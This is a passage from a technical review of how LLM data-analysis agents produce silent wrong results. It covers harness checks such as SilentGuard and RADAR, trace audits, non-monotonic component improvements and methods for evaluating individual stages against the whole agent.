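The evidence used to judge a result mattered as much as enforcing the judgment. In another version, a separate model judged each result and the harness blocked any it flagged. The share of wrong answers was 70.8% when the judge was given only the service's reply, and 6.1% when it was also given the results of the extra queries.

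More capable models also failed to catch wrong intermediate results. With no check, GPT-5.6 Sol gave a wrong count in 89.4% of faulty runs, more than either of the smaller GPT-5.6 models. A warning brought this down to 11.3%, but Sol's accuracy on fault-free tasks also fell, from 98.6% to 77.8%. When the harness withheld the count, Sol gave no wrong answers in faulty runs and got every fault-free task right.

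SilentGuard avoids wrong answers mainly by giving no answer. On tasks with a fault, the share of correct answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4%. If a quarter of tasks had a fault, Dip and colleagues estimate that SilentGuard would answer 67% of tasks and get 3.3% of those answers wrong, compared with 90% answered and 24.6% of those wrong without a check. Whether this is a good trade depends on how much a wrong number would harm the user.

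The check also misses any fault that leaves the total unchanged. If a service counts partly refunded orders as "refunded", both counts can be wrong and still add up to 1,000. The check can also reject correct counts when values are missing. If 50 orders have no refund status and the service leaves them out of both counts, the sum is only 950. On six new types of fault, SilentGuard's harness cut wrong answers from 61.1% to 24.5%, but correct answers also fell, from 38.9% to 19.0%.

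### How RADAR checks an operation

RADAR, the harness that Yan and colleagues presented in September 2026, applies outside checks to data analysis itself. The model still decides what to compute, but it submits each step as one of eight typed operations, for tasks such as loading a table, inspecting a column, running a database query or Python code, and submitting an answer. Each type has fixed fields; a query, for example, must name the tables it reads and the table it produces.

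After each operation, RADAR records its input and output, including column names and row counts. Before running a new query, it checks the query against a list of rules, skipping any rule that doesn't cover that kind of query or that needs evidence the records don't contain. If a rule finds a conflict, RADAR rejects the query and returns the conflict, the evidence and suggestions for a revision.

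One rule checks whether the text value in a filter exists in the column. The rule applies only when RADAR has a complete list of the column's values. Let $L$ be the list that RADAR got by inspecting the column, $d$ the number of distinct values in the column, ignoring blanks, and $\tau$ the longest list it will request. The list is complete if

$$0 < d \le \tau \quad \text{and} \quad |L| = |\mathrm{set}(L)| = d$$

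where $\mathrm{set}(L)$ is the list without duplicates. In other words, the list has no repeats and is as long as the number of distinct values.

Suppose the model has to select American orders and writes `country = 'United States'`, but the column contains only "USA" and "Canada". Inspecting the column gives $L$ = (USA, Canada) and $d = 2$. The length of $L$ equals $d$, so the list is complete, and "United States" isn't on it. RADAR rejects the filter and returns the two values to the model, which can then change the filter to `country = 'USA'`. If the same two values had come only from a preview, RADAR would have let the query run, because "United States" might appear further down the column.

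The other example is the pair of top-five rankings that an earlier agent merged without a way to match their rows. In SQL, the language of most databases, such a merge might look like this:

```sql
SELECT a.product, b.product
FROM top_by_revenue a, top_by_orders b
```

The query pairs every row of one ranking with every row of the other, which gives 5 × 5 = 25 rows, only five of which pair products of the same rank. The database has run the query as written, and the table looks well formed. RADAR rejects the query because its records show that both inputs have five rows and the query has no condition for pairing them. It then asks the model either to add a condition or to state that every combination is intended. With `WHERE a.rank = b.rank`, the result has five rows, one for each rank.

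If a query returns no rows, RADAR runs further checks on the values and join keys and sends the findings to the model. The model then decides whether to revise the query, since an empty result can be correct. In another of Yan and colleagues' examples, a join silently dropped one year of data. RADAR's record of a later inspection showed that the year was missing, and the model repaired the join.

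### What RADAR catches

Yan and colleagues compared RADAR with DS-STAR, an earlier agent in which a model repeatedly checks the plan against the code and its results. Both agents used DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the 1,054 tasks of KramaBench, DA-Code and DABStep. DS-STAR scored zero on 580 tasks, and 405 of these were the silent errors mentioned earlier. An agent with a built-in review step therefore still delivered a normal-looking wrong result in 38% of all tasks.

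RADAR reduced silent errors to 289 and tasks with no delivered result from 84 to 24. It made fewer silent errors than DS-STAR while answering more tasks, so the reduction did not come from withholding more answers.

The researchers removed one mechanism at a time to find out where the gain came from. Silent errors rose from 289 to 377 without the checks, feedback and automatic repairs, and to 409 without the exploration stage. In that stage, RADAR searches the files before the analysis starts and gives the model relevant rows and passages, their sources, and how much of each file it has inspected. Better information therefore prevented more silent errors than checking did. In the Eurostat experiment, too, supplying the dataset's codes helped more than retrying after errors.

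The checks seem inexpensive. On KramaBench, RADAR cost $1.16 in total and took 89 seconds per task, compared with $6.38 and 636 seconds for the best-scoring alternative. It also scored highest with a different model, GPT-5.6 Luna, at 0.738 compared with 0.610 for the best alternative. But the audit of silent errors covered only runs that scored zero, so it missed any silent errors in partly correct answers.

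### Choices that no rule can check

RADAR was much better at preventing wrong transformations, such as faulty joins, than wrong scope or selection, such as using the wrong records. Among tasks with a delivered result, transformation errors fell from 12.4% to 3.7%, while scope errors fell only from 17.6% to 15.6%. In counts calculated from these rates, transformation errors fell from about 120 to 38, and scope errors from about 171 to 161. Scope errors made up more than half of the silent errors that remained.

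For example, the filter rule can catch a value in the query that doesn't appear in the data, but it doesn't check for values in the data that the query omits. If a column contains both "North" and "north", the filter `region = 'North'` passes because "North" is in the column, but the query leaves out every order listed under "north". RADAR's record may show both spellings, but the model has to identify them as the same region.

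Other choices, such as using the shipping date instead of the order date, create no conflict. A rule could detect the mistake only if someone had already specified which date defines revenue. Yan and colleagues deliberately leave such interpretation to the model. The pairing rule has the same limit. It requires some condition but can't check whether the user wanted to match products by rank or by name.

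RADAR also did worse than DS-STAR on DABStep's 72 easy questions, with 80.6% accuracy against 86.1%. That is a difference of four answers, so it could be chance, or a stricter harness could hinder simple tasks. On the 378 hard questions, RADAR answered about 178 correctly and DS-STAR about 86.

### Auditing the computation behind an answer

Another approach is to audit the recorded computation, or trace, as well as the answer. This can reveal errors that don't change the result. For example, a query that mistakenly includes trial accounts will still return the correct top region if that region leads with or without them, but it may return the wrong one on next month's data.

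*Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* sets out seven requirements for a trace. It has to make the computation explicit, be executable, use columns that exist, apply the operations the user asked for, give the same result when rerun, support the final answer and be open to inspection. To make these requirements checkable, the model can write an execution contract before it writes the query. The contract lists the tables, join key, filters, grouping and measure, and a program compares the query with it. If the contract excludes trial accounts and the query doesn't, the program can block the answer.

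The paper also measures how often correct answers have invalid traces:

$$\text{CAIT} = \frac{\text{correct answers with an invalid trace}}{\text{all correct answers}}$$

The test used Claude Haiku 4.5 on 100 database questions, with three ways of prompting. The published rates imply these counts:

| Prompt | Correct, valid trace | Correct, invalid trace | Wrong, valid trace | Wrong, invalid trace |
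|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query only | 9 | 11 | 30 | 50 |
| Summary, then query | 9 | 13 | 34 | 44 |
| Contract, then query | 13 | 11 | 27 | 49 |

The CAIT rates were 55.0%, 59.1% and 45.8%. These rates are very uncertain because there were so few correct answers. The 95% interval for the contract prompt runs from 25.6% to 67.2%, so the test can't show that contracts help. The rates are also probably too high, because the checker compared each query with a reference query and could reject an equivalent one written differently.

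A valid trace was also weak evidence of a correct answer. Over all three prompts, 31 of 122 answers with valid traces were correct (25%), compared with 35 of 178 with invalid traces (20%). Some of the answers marked wrong may have been based on reasonable readings of an ambiguous question. But this version of the audit would have helped very little in deciding which answers to show a user.

It also had the reference query, which a deployed agent lacks. In ordinary use, a program can compare the model's query only with the model's own contract. If the model used the shipping date in both, they agree and the audit passes. But the contract would contain a short line showing that the period depends on `ship_date`, and a manager who read it could object without understanding the code.

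## Why a better component can make the whole agent worse

Developers usually improve an agent one part at a time. They swap in a stronger model, a better file reader or a clearer prompt, check that the new part does its own job better, and expect the agent to give more correct answers. This assumption is called monotonicity, and anyone who picks the best model for each step separately also makes it.

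A local score measures one component's output, and an end-to-end score measures the agent's final result on the user's task. Let $s_i(c)$ be the local score of version $c$ of component $i$, and $S$ the end-to-end score of an agent with components $c_1, \dots, c_n$. Monotonicity says that

$$s_i(c_i') \ge s_i(c_i) \;\Rightarrow\; S(c_1, \dots, c_i', \dots, c_n) \ge S(c_1, \dots, c_i, \dots, c_n)$$

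for every component and every choice of the others.

In a real agent, a step's success depends on its input, so improving one step can change the success rates of others. In the earlier example of five independent steps at 95%, raising one to 99% would lift the agent's success rate from 77.4% to 80.6%. That calculation assumes the other four steps stay at 95% whatever input they receive.

Suppose a component produces output $z$ with probability $p(z)$. Let $u(z)$ be the local grade for that output, and $q(z)$ the chance that the rest of the agent succeeds from there. Then

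$$s = \sum_z p(z)\,u(z) \qquad \text{and} \qquad S = \sum_z p(z)\,q(z)$$

A new version of the component changes $p$. If it produces more of the outputs that score well on the local test but that the rest of the agent handles badly, $s$ rises and $S$ falls.

### How an improvement can backfire

Developers may have adjusted a later component to compensate for the old errors. Suppose the sales manager's file reader returns revenue in cents instead of dollars, and a developer has added "divide revenue by 100" to the prompt. Fixing the reader makes every total 100 times too small until someone removes that line.

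The new output may also be better on average but worse where it matters. Imagine an agent with a component that reads 1,000 orders from scanned pages into a table with ten columns. The old version gets 96% of the 10,000 cells right, and all 400 errors are in a column of free-text notes. The new version gets 99% right, but its 100 errors are all in the revenue column, so one order in ten now has the wrong revenue.

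Two changes can also compete for the same space or time. A longer table preview and a fuller list of business definitions might each help alone, but together they could push the user's first message out of the agent's limited memory. Extra checks can do similar damage by using up the turns the agent is allowed.

### The image-captioning study

Researchers described these problems before language-model agents existed. *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2017) studied a system that captioned photographs. A visual detector listed words for what was in the photo. A language model, which had no access to the photo, turned the words into 500 likely captions, and a reranker chose the one that fitted the photo best. The researchers paid online workers to correct one component's output, ran the rest of the system on the corrected version and had workers rate the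 final captions.

Correcting one component's mistake can make the whole system's output worse, which Nushi and colleagues call non-monotonic error. In one example, a captioning system's detector wrongly listed "computer" for a photo of a teddy bear wearing glasses. Correcting the list made the caption worse because the language model gave a low probability to a teddy bear wearing glasses and produced a caption about a person instead.

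They also describe component entanglement, in which the parts affect each other so much that nobody can trace an error to just one of them. The caption for another photo mentioned a blender that wasn't there. The detector had listed "blender" with a low score, the language model had used the word in an implausible sentence, and the reranker had chosen that sentence despite the low score.

The table shows how often workers rated the captions satisfactory after each correction, over 1,000 photos.

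| Corrected output | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Detector, objects only | 69.1% |
| Detector, activities only | 57.1% |
| Detector, all corrections | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% |
| All three components | 86.9% |

Correcting the activities lowered the result by 0.7 points, a difference of only seven captions, which could easily be chance. Correcting both activities and objects also did slightly worse than correcting objects alone. The individual photos are better evidence, because a reader can follow how the correction led to the worse caption.

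### When retraining doesn't help

Retraining the later component on the new output doesn't always fix the problem, as *Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) showed. The paper defines a self-defeating improvement as a change that improves one model but makes at least one later model worse, even after the later models have been retrained.

To explain how this happens, they split the later model's error into parts. Let $v$ be the earlier model and $L$ the later model's actual loss, where lower is better. $L^*$ is the lowest loss possible in principle. $L_v$ is the lowest loss that any later model could reach using $v$'s output, and $L_{v,H}$ is the lowest that the chosen type of later model could reach. Then

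$$L - L^* = \underbrace{(L_v - L^*)}_{\text{upstream}} + \underbrace{(L_{v,H} - L_v)}_{\text{approximation}} + \underbrace{(L - L_{v,H})}_{\text{estimation}}$$

The upstream error grows if the earlier model discards something the later one needs. For example, a model that gets better at telling cats from dogs may start to represent all dogs alike, which makes it harder for a later model to identify breeds. The approximation error grows if the later model is too simple for the new output. The estimation error grows if the later model could use the new output but has too little training data to learn how.

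When a later model uses the outputs of two earlier models, improving one of them can also make the agent worse. If their errors cancel out, correcting one model lets the other's errors affect the result. The improved model may also come to agree with the other on everything, so the later model gains no information from having both.

Wu and colleagues tested a system of the kind used in self-driving cars. One model estimates how far each point shifts between the left and right camera images. The system calculates distance from that shift, and two other models then detect cars and pedestrians. Training the first model with a different objective cut its average error from 1.28 to 1.21. The researchers retrained the detectors, which were of two types (P-RCNN and F-PTNET), and scored them by average precision, where higher is better.

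| Detector | Old estimates | Improved estimates | Perfect estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, P-RCNN | 39.9 | 38.8 | 68.1 |
| Cars, F-PTNET | 33.6 | 32.8 | 55.5 |
| Pedestrians, P-RCNN | 34.4 | 27.6 | 55.2 |
| Pedestrians, F-PTNET | 43.0 | 43.1 | 62.2 |
| Pedestrians, P-RCNN, trained on nearby people only | 30.5 | 34.2 | 55.2 |
| Pedestrians, F-PTNET, trained on nearby people only | 44.1 | 46.1 | 62.2 |

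The new estimates were more accurate within 20 metres and less accurate beyond that. Most cars are farther away, so car detection got slightly worse. This is an upstream error, because the gains at close range raised the average accuracy even though fewer cars are there.

The pedestrian result is stranger, because the test counted only people within 20 metres, where the estimates had improved. Wu and colleagues suggest that training on distant pedestrians, whose shapes had become noisier, made it harder for the detectors to learn what a pedestrian looks like. When they removed the distant pedestrians from the training data, the new estimates helped both detectors, but P-RCNN only returned to about its original score, reaching 34.2 compared with 34.4.

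The published scores have no error bars, so the drops of about one point for cars could be chance. The drop of almost seven points for P-RCNN on pedestrians is harder to attribute to chance, although F-PTNET hardly changed on the same measure.

The systems in both studies are now outdated, since they used small specialised models trained separately. A current language model can usually read a new table format without retraining, so approximation and estimation errors are probably less of a problem in agents. Upstream error affects agents in the same way as the older systems, for example when a preview or summary leaves out what the next step needs. Adaptation to old errors also occurs in agents, mostly in prompts and control code that developers wrote around a component's earlier behaviour.

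### The interaction effect

To find out whether two changes work well together, a developer can test the agent with neither, with each one and with both. If $S_0$ is the score before any change, $S_A$ and $S_B$ are the scores with one change, and $S_{AB}$ is the score with both, the interaction effect is

$$I = (S_{AB} - S_0) - [(S_A - S_0) + (S_B - S_0)]$$

In *Beneath the Surface*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculated how much the gain from combining changes differs from the sum of their separate gains, using agents that handle simulated bank customers. Automatic methods called HyperAgents and AHE had rewritten the agents' harnesses while the model, GPT-5.4, stayed the same. The researchers then split each set of changes into two parts.

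In one agent, change A gave the model structured tools in place of a plain command line, and change B told it how to work through a customer's request. The agent succeeded in 27.4% of runs with neither change, 34.4% with A, 32.0% with B and 32.6% with both. So

$$I = (32.6 - 27.4) - [(34.4 - 27.4) + (32.0 - 27.4)] = 5.2 - 11.6 = -6.4$$

The published value, from unrounded scores, is −6.3.

A negative interaction doesn't by itself mean that the changes interfere. If both fix the same five tasks out of 100, the separate gains add up to ten points and the combined gain is five, with no harm done. To find out whether B hurts an agent that already has A, we can rearrange the formula:

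$$S_{AB} - S_A = (S_B - S_0) + I = 4.6 - 6.4 = -1.8$$

B raised the score by 4.6 points on its own but lowered it by 1.8 when added to A. Overlap between the two can't alone explain a drop, though chance could. Wang and colleagues had to rewrite B's instructions for the command line to test it without A, so the two tests of B differed slightly.

| Method and harness | Neither | A | B | Both | $I$ (95% interval) |
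|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyperAgents, MiniSWE | 27.4 | 34.4 | 32.0 | 32.6 | −6.3 (−11.7 to −1.2) |
| HyperAgents, Codex | 30.3 | 37.2 | 36.5 | 36.9 | −6.6 (−12.6 to −0.6) |
| AHE, MiniSWE | 27.4 | 28.2 | 32.1 | 32.9 | 0.0 (−4.5 to 4.9) |
| AHE, Codex | 30.3 | 29.6 | 34.8 | 36.2 | +2.1 (−2.2 to 6.2) |

Each score comes from 97 tasks run eight times, but the intervals are still about ten points wide. The formula combines four scores. If each has an independent standard error $\sigma$, the interaction has a standard error of $2\sigma$, compared with $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$ for a before-and-after comparison. Measuring the interaction as precisely as that comparison takes twice as many runs per version.

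### Combined changes in 2026 harnesses

Experiments on harnesses mostly score each change by its effect on the whole agent, then test whether changes that help separately still help together. This is slightly different from testing monotonicity.

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) introduced AHE in *Agentic Harness Engineering*. They took the four changes with which AHE had improved a coding agent, added each one separately to the original agent, and tested each version on 89 tasks, 30 of them hard.

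| Change | All tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.7% | 51.7% |
| Memory of past lessons | 75.3% | 63.3% |
| Tools | 73.0% | 46.7% |
| Check before finishing | 71.9% | 50.0% |
| System prompt | 67.4% | 46.7% |
| All four | 77.0% | 53.3% |

The gains from the three changes that helped sum to 11.1 points, but the full agent gained only 7.3. Lin and colleagues suggest that several of the changes told the agent to re-check its work, so together they made it use up its turns on redundant checks.

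That is plausible, but the scores are weak evidence for it. The full agent also includes the new system prompt, which lowered the score by 2.3 points on its own. With that loss included, the separate effects add up to 8.8 points, and the remaining gap of 1.5 points amounts to little more than one task. On the hard tasks, the separate effects add up to about zero, and the full agent gained 1.6 points. Adding the separate effects therefore predicts the full agent's results quite well.

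The table is better evidence that an overall gain can hide a loss. The new tools raised the total score by 3.3 points but lowered the score on hard tasks by 5. In this test, a user with only hard tasks would have done better with memory alone, by three tasks out of 30.

Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Research*, found that the best individual modules don't always make the best combination. Their system, ScholarEvolve, builds new versions of five harness modules from ideas in research papers and then combines them. With the Qwen3.5-27B model, the best skills module scored 75.4% on its own, and a combination of five new modules that included it scored 80.7%. Replacing it with a skills module that had scored 73.7% on its own raised the combination to 84.8%. A developer who chose the skills module by its individual score would therefore have scored no higher with all five new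 modules than with the new memory module alone, which scored 81.3%.

These scores come from 57 tasks, each run three times. The gap between the two skills modules is about one task, and the weaker module's score had a standard deviation of 7 points between runs, so it may not be weaker. The gap between the combinations is only two or three tasks per run. Yang and colleagues chose the combination using these same tasks, which probably inflates the winner's score. On 168 separate test tasks, the chosen agent scored 81.4%, still well above the original agent's 69.0%.

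In this experiment, the five modules' separate gains couldn't have added up fully. They total 40.6 points, and the original agent scored 67.8%, so the sum would be 108.4%.

An experiment by Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *Beyond the Model* is closer to the original question, because the component clearly did its own job better. They added context compression, which shortens the history that an agent sends to the model, to a simple coding agent. It cut the text sent by 54% with Qwen3.7-Max and 77% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but the agent's scores on 200 programming tasks fell by 4.86 and 3.85 points respectively. They suggest that compression removed requirements and debugging details that the model needed later.

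### Generic prompt improvements

Prompts are the easiest component to change, and general advice such as "verify your results" looks harmless. In *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, Commey (2026) tested adding such advice to the prompts of two small models. The tasks included extracting data in a strict format and answering questions from supplied text, with citations.

When Commey added a set of generic rules to the user's prompt, Qwen 2.5 went from 4 to 22 correct extractions out of 30, but its acceptable cited answers fell from 26 to 9. The 95% intervals for the cited answers are 70% to 95% before and 17% to 48% after, so the fall is very unlikely to be chance. With Llama 3, the same rules raised acceptable cited answers slightly, from 19 to 22.

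Commey wrote another version that avoided conflicts with the task by telling the model to keep to the required format and sources. Cited answers still fell from 26 to 21 for Qwen and from 19 to 16 for Llama, though these drops are small enough to be chance.

If one agent used this prompt for both steps, it could still improve overall. Assuming the steps are independent, the chance that Qwen gets both right would rise from about 12% to 22%. But an agent that only answered questions would get much worse. Commey ran each case once, and the checks tested for citation marks and expected words, not whether the answer was fully supported.

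Wang and colleagues tried generic reminders with the much stronger GPT-5.4. The reminders hardly changed the results in the MiniSWE harness. In Codex, they lowered success from 30.3% to 28.6% on the banking tasks and from 69.9% to 65.7% on coding tasks. By contrast, 15 of 16 specific changes beat the matching generic reminder.

### How often improvements help

The same experiments largely support the objection that most component improvements do help. In the captioning study, correcting each of the three components separately gained 10.2, 1.5 and 15.8 points. Correcting all three together gained 29.1, slightly more than the sum of 27.5. Perfect distance estimates greatly improved every detector that Wu and colleagues tested, even though a small improvement in the estimates had made some detectors worse.

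Agent components often combine well too. In Yang and colleagues' tests, every module helped on its own, and the final combination beat the best single module by 3.5 points with Qwen and 4.7 with GPT-5.4-mini. Hu and colleagues' agent gained 7.37 and 6.21 points with all its components, more than with any one of them, even though context compression and another component had each lowered its score on their own. Six of the eight complete agents in Wang and colleagues' study beat both of their tested parts. In one case, two changes to a coding agent each lowered its score from 69.9% (to 69.1% and 68.0%), so a developer testing them separately would have rejected both, but the complete agent reached 72.6%.

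Components that interfere with each other may also do less harm in stronger models. Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, tested all 32 combinations of planning, tools, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. On questions that require several facts, the small model Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.233 out of 1 with tools alone and 0.177 with all five components. That comparison used 100 questions and ten repetitions, and tools alone scored higher in eight of the repetitions. With Claude Haiku 4.5, adding the other four components to tools made almost no difference.

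A component can also help some models and hurt others, as the switch from Python to HTML charts did. Adding reflection to tools lowered the small Llama model's score from 0.284 to 0.212 but raised the 70-billion-parameter version's from 0.369 to 0.441, although each score comes from a single run.

Liu's results suggest that interactions between components matter less than the paper's title implies. A formula that adds up a fixed effect for each component explained 91.6% of the variation in scores between the 32 versions of the small agent. Adding terms for pairs of components made its predictions on held-out versions worse. But most of that variation comes from tools. Versions with tools scored 0.204 on average, and the rest scored 0.043. A formula can predict that difference correctly and still be bad at identifying the best of the better versions.

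The success rate in these experiments probably overstates how often an ordinary change helps. Most of the changes that Wang and colleagues tested came from agents selected in a search for higher scores, which had already removed many unhelpful changes. Even so, all sixteen improved agents in the study lost some tasks that the original agent had solved at least once in eight attempts. One gained 5.2 points overall, solving 13 new tasks and losing 10 old ones. *Beyond the Leaderboard* similarly finds that the wider research shows real progress on short, narrow tasks but no reliable way for agents to turn skill at sub-tasks into reliability on the whole task.

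## Measuring the components and the whole agent

A component can get better at its own job while the agent gets worse, so a developer has to measure both. An end-to-end score measures how often the agent gets users' tasks right, but it doesn't identify which component to change. A developer can use a local score to find a component that does its job badly, but can't tell from that score how many final answers are wrong as a result.

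*DSAgentBench* (2026), a data-science benchmark, scores only the end result. An agent may use any application, and a task counts as solved if the output passes a fixed Python check. This treats unusual methods fairly, but the score does not show whether a task failed because of a wrong filter or a wrong axis. *AgenticDataBench* (2026) adds a second step, in which a language model compares the agent's solution with a reference and names the skills that the agent misapplied. This helps developers locate the fault, but the accuracy of the diagnosis depends on the language model.

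An end-to-end score measures the whole agent, even when a leaderboard lists it under a model's name. Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 58.0% on a benchmark of command-line tasks in one harness and 79.8% in another. They argue that coding benchmarks lack component-level signal, so when a task fails after running for hours, a developer may not know what to fix. They contrast this with ordinary software testing, where programmers use both unit tests, which check the parts separately, and integration tests, which check them together.

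They also answer two objections. The first is that end-to-end scores reflect real use. They agree, and object only to relying on those scores alone. The second is that component tests take too many resources. They reply that crediting the wrong component for an improvement wastes more, and that even one local score helps. This reply is plausible, but they give no figures for the resources used or wasted.

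A bad result from one component doesn't always spoil the final output. *From Logs to Faults* (2026) injected faults into single stages of systems that search documents and answer questions, and found that the rest of the system sometimes compensated.

### Three ways to test a stage

Suppose the sales agent has three stages, which read the file, compute a table of totals and plot it. The simplest test is to save the loaded data, the table and the chart from a normal run and score each against a correct version. DeepChart scored the data file separately from the chart in this way. The scores show where results first go wrong, but they also penalize later stages for earlier errors, since a plotting stage that receives a total of 600 instead of 1,000 can't draw the right bar.

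Gold inputs remove that unfairness. The evaluator prepares a correct table for every task, gives it to the plotting stage in place of the agent's own, and scores the chart. Preparing the tables takes work, and the evaluator must be able to insert them before the agent plots. An agent that loads, sums and plots in a single program doesn't allow this unless the evaluator splits the program.

The third test replaces one component and runs the whole agent again on the same tasks, keeping the other components and the test conditions the same. *MedicalHarness* (2026), which compares harnesses on medical tasks, holds constant the model version, serving software, context window, time limit and random seeds.

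The effect of removing a component also depends on what replaces it. *PublicAgent* (2025) tested a data-analysis agent by removing one of its four sub-agents at a time and having the orchestrator do the missing work. Depending on the model, the full agent's reports won between 76% and 100% of comparisons with reports made without the analysis sub-agent. This is good evidence that a specialised sub-agent beat the orchestrator at analysis, but it does not show how the sub-agent would compare with a better orchestrator.

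### A plotting stage with two scores

Suppose an evaluator runs the plotting stage on 100 tasks twice, once with gold tables and once with the agent's own tables. A chart counts as correct if it answers the manager's question.

| Input to the plotting stage | Correct charts |
|---|---|
| Gold tables | 90% |
| The agent's own tables | 55% |

With this plotting stage, the agent gets about 35 fewer charts right per 100 when it uses its own tables instead of the gold tables. Treating the two scores as separate samples gives a 95% interval of about 24 to 46 points for this gap, so it is very unlikely to be chance. The ten failures on gold tables come from the plotting stage or from the grading.

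The gap doesn't show that 35 of the agent's tables were wrong. Here are two agents that would both produce these scores:

| | Correct tables | Correct charts from them | Wrong tables | Correct charts from them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 60 | 54 | 40 | 1 |
| Agent 2 | 85 | 54 | 15 | 1 |

Agent 1's plotting stage succeeds on 90% of correct tables, the same rate as with gold tables, so the agent's problem is the wrong tables it produces. Agent 2 makes far fewer wrong tables, but its plotting stage succeeds on only 64% of the correct ones, perhaps because those tables have an extra column or put the regions in a different place from the gold tables. Neither headline score reveals this mismatched hand-off.

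The difference affects what to fix. A plotting stage that drew every correct table correctly would raise Agent 1 from 55 to 61 correct charts and Agent 2 from 55 to 86. The evaluator has to score each agent's own tables as well to tell the two agents apart, which combines the first two tests.

The gap also doesn't show whether the file reader or the totals stage caused a wrong table. The evaluator could find out by giving the totals stage gold data and letting the agent continue from there. The result depends on how the evaluator defines a correct chart. If a chart only had to match the table it came from, a wrong table could not explain a failed chart, and a score of 55% would point to the plotting stage.

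### Gold inputs in a seven-stage pipeline

Horstmann, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline*, ran this kind of test on real scientific work. The pipeline starts with videos of fruit flies whose neurons researchers control with light. An agent has to track the flies, locate their legs, classify their movements and finally test whether the light changed how long their feet stay on the ground. The researchers gave agents each stage as a separate task, then the whole pipeline at once. They also took the code from the full runs and fed it gold inputs. The table shows the average score on the final stage, where 1.00 is a pass:

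| Final stage | Claude Code, Opus 4.6 | Codex, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| As a separate task | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| In the full pipeline, own inputs | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| Same, with gold fly tracking | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| Same, with all inputs gold | 0.93 | 0.83 |

Correcting fly tracking alone hardly changed the final result, even though no agent had passed that stage in any trial, because other stages before the last one were also failing. When every input was correct, both agents' scores rose most or all of the way to their scores on the separate task. Horstmann and colleagues attribute Claude Code's remaining shortfall partly to weaker code in the final stage, but with three trials and a standard deviation of 0.12, the difference between 0.93 and 1.00 could easily be chance.

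Several of the stages that the researchers could score independently of earlier ones also got worse in the full pipeline, so wrong inputs weren't the only cause of the decline. Claude Code's score for locating the flies' legs fell from 1.38 to 0.70, and Codex's from 1.36 to 0.25. The agents seem to have put less work into each stage when they had seven to do. Claude Code trained its models for fewer rounds, Codex dropped a training step that it had always used in the separate task, and nearly half of the submitted leg-tracking and walking models didn't follow the required file format.

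A stage can therefore do well alone on gold inputs and worse inside the agent on the same inputs. To separate this loss from the loss caused by errors in earlier stages, an evaluator needs to test the stage alone, in the full task with gold inputs, and in the full task with the inputs the agent produces. The evidence comes from one pipeline with few trials, and newer models may well keep up their effort for longer, but the same three tests would work for any agent with separable stages.

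### The paired protocol in ADRA-Bank

*ADRA-Bank* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for agents that search the academic literature and write reports, and it includes a paired test. Each of its 200 tasks comes from a published paper. For each task, experts wrote a gold plan $T^*$, collected a gold set of sources $E^*$, and wrote 15 to 20 true-or-false statements for checking the report.

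A planner $\pi$ turns the question $Q$ into a plan $T$, a retriever $\rho$ finds sources $E$, and a reasoner $\sigma$ writes the report $R$. Leaving out the search tools and budget, the end-to-end mode is

$$T = \pi(Q), \qquad E = \rho(Q, T), \qquad R = \sigma(Q, T, E)$$

and the isolated mode is

$$T = \pi(Q), \qquad E = \rho(Q, T^*), \qquad R = \sigma(Q, T^*, E^*)$$

The planner comes first, so its test is the same in both modes. In isolated mode, the retriever gets the gold plan, and the reasoner gets the gold plan and the gold sources.

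In end-to-end mode, the reasoner scored 47.8 out of 100 for Google's research agent and 47.7 for OpenAI's. In isolated mode, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 56.4 and OpenAI's o3 scored 53.7, which are 8.6 and 6.0 points higher. These gaps can't be attributed with confidence to bad plans and sources alone, because the end-to-end tests used finished commercial products and the isolated tests used bare models, so the harness changed along with the inputs.

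The gold sources may also make some tasks too easy. For tasks based on a research paper, the gold source is the paper itself, which the experts used to write the statements. For tasks based on a review paper, the gold sources are the works in the review's bibliography. OpenAI's gap was 11.0 points on the research-paper tasks and 1.0 on the review-paper tasks. But Google's gap was smaller on the research-paper tasks, at 4.4 points compared with 12.7, so this can't be the whole explanation.

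Guo and colleagues conclude that planning is the main bottleneck, partly because no model scored above 28.4 on it. A low planning score is hard to interpret because the gold plan follows the outline of one paper, so a sensible plan that approached the question differently would also score badly. As the fly pipeline showed, fixing the stage with the worst local score also may not help much.

### What replacement studies measure

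In *Component Replacement in LLM Agents*, Zhang and Chang (2026) reviewed how well published experiments support claims about replaced components. They searched the literature in September 2026 and mapped 348 studies of components that make decisions for an agent, such as which tools to offer or when to stop. Of these, 222 reported a local score, and 142 of those also reported a measured task result. But a study can report both without measuring them in the same comparison.

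They then examined 94 comparison records, 92 from 40 of these studies and two from studies outside the 348. In 33 records, researchers had run the changed agent on full tasks and measured the outcome. In another 49, they had measured something narrower, such as whether the agent loaded the right skill. The other 12 were diagnostic summaries.

Only 14 of the 33 full-task comparisons included an interval or a statistical test for the difference itself. Nine of those favoured the new component, one favoured the old one, three were inconclusive, and one showed that the new component was not worse by more than a set margin. The other 19 gave only point estimates, and 13 of them favoured the new component.

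In some of the records, local and end-to-end scores moved in opposite directions. SchemaRouter, a system that chooses which data fields to show the model, had a setting that picked fields better (0.75 against 0.59) but gave fewer right answers (0.56 against 0.71). BoR adjusts the length of the list of tools it offers an agent. When the right tool was on the list, the agent chose it 93.1% of the time, compared with 87.1% for a fixed list of five, but end-to-end accuracy was lower, at 71.7% against 73.3%. Dividing end-to-end accuracy by the local score suggests that the right tool was on the adjustable list for about 77% of queries and on the fixed list for about 84%, and the local score excludes the queries where it was missing.

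The review's counts describe the records that Zhang and Chang collected, not the field as a whole. They didn't choose the records at random, and they added some to check claims in their own drafts. Language models did much of the coding, and no second person coded the records independently. The individual cases are more useful than the totals because readers can check the cases against the original studies.

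### Splitting the gain between a rule and a response

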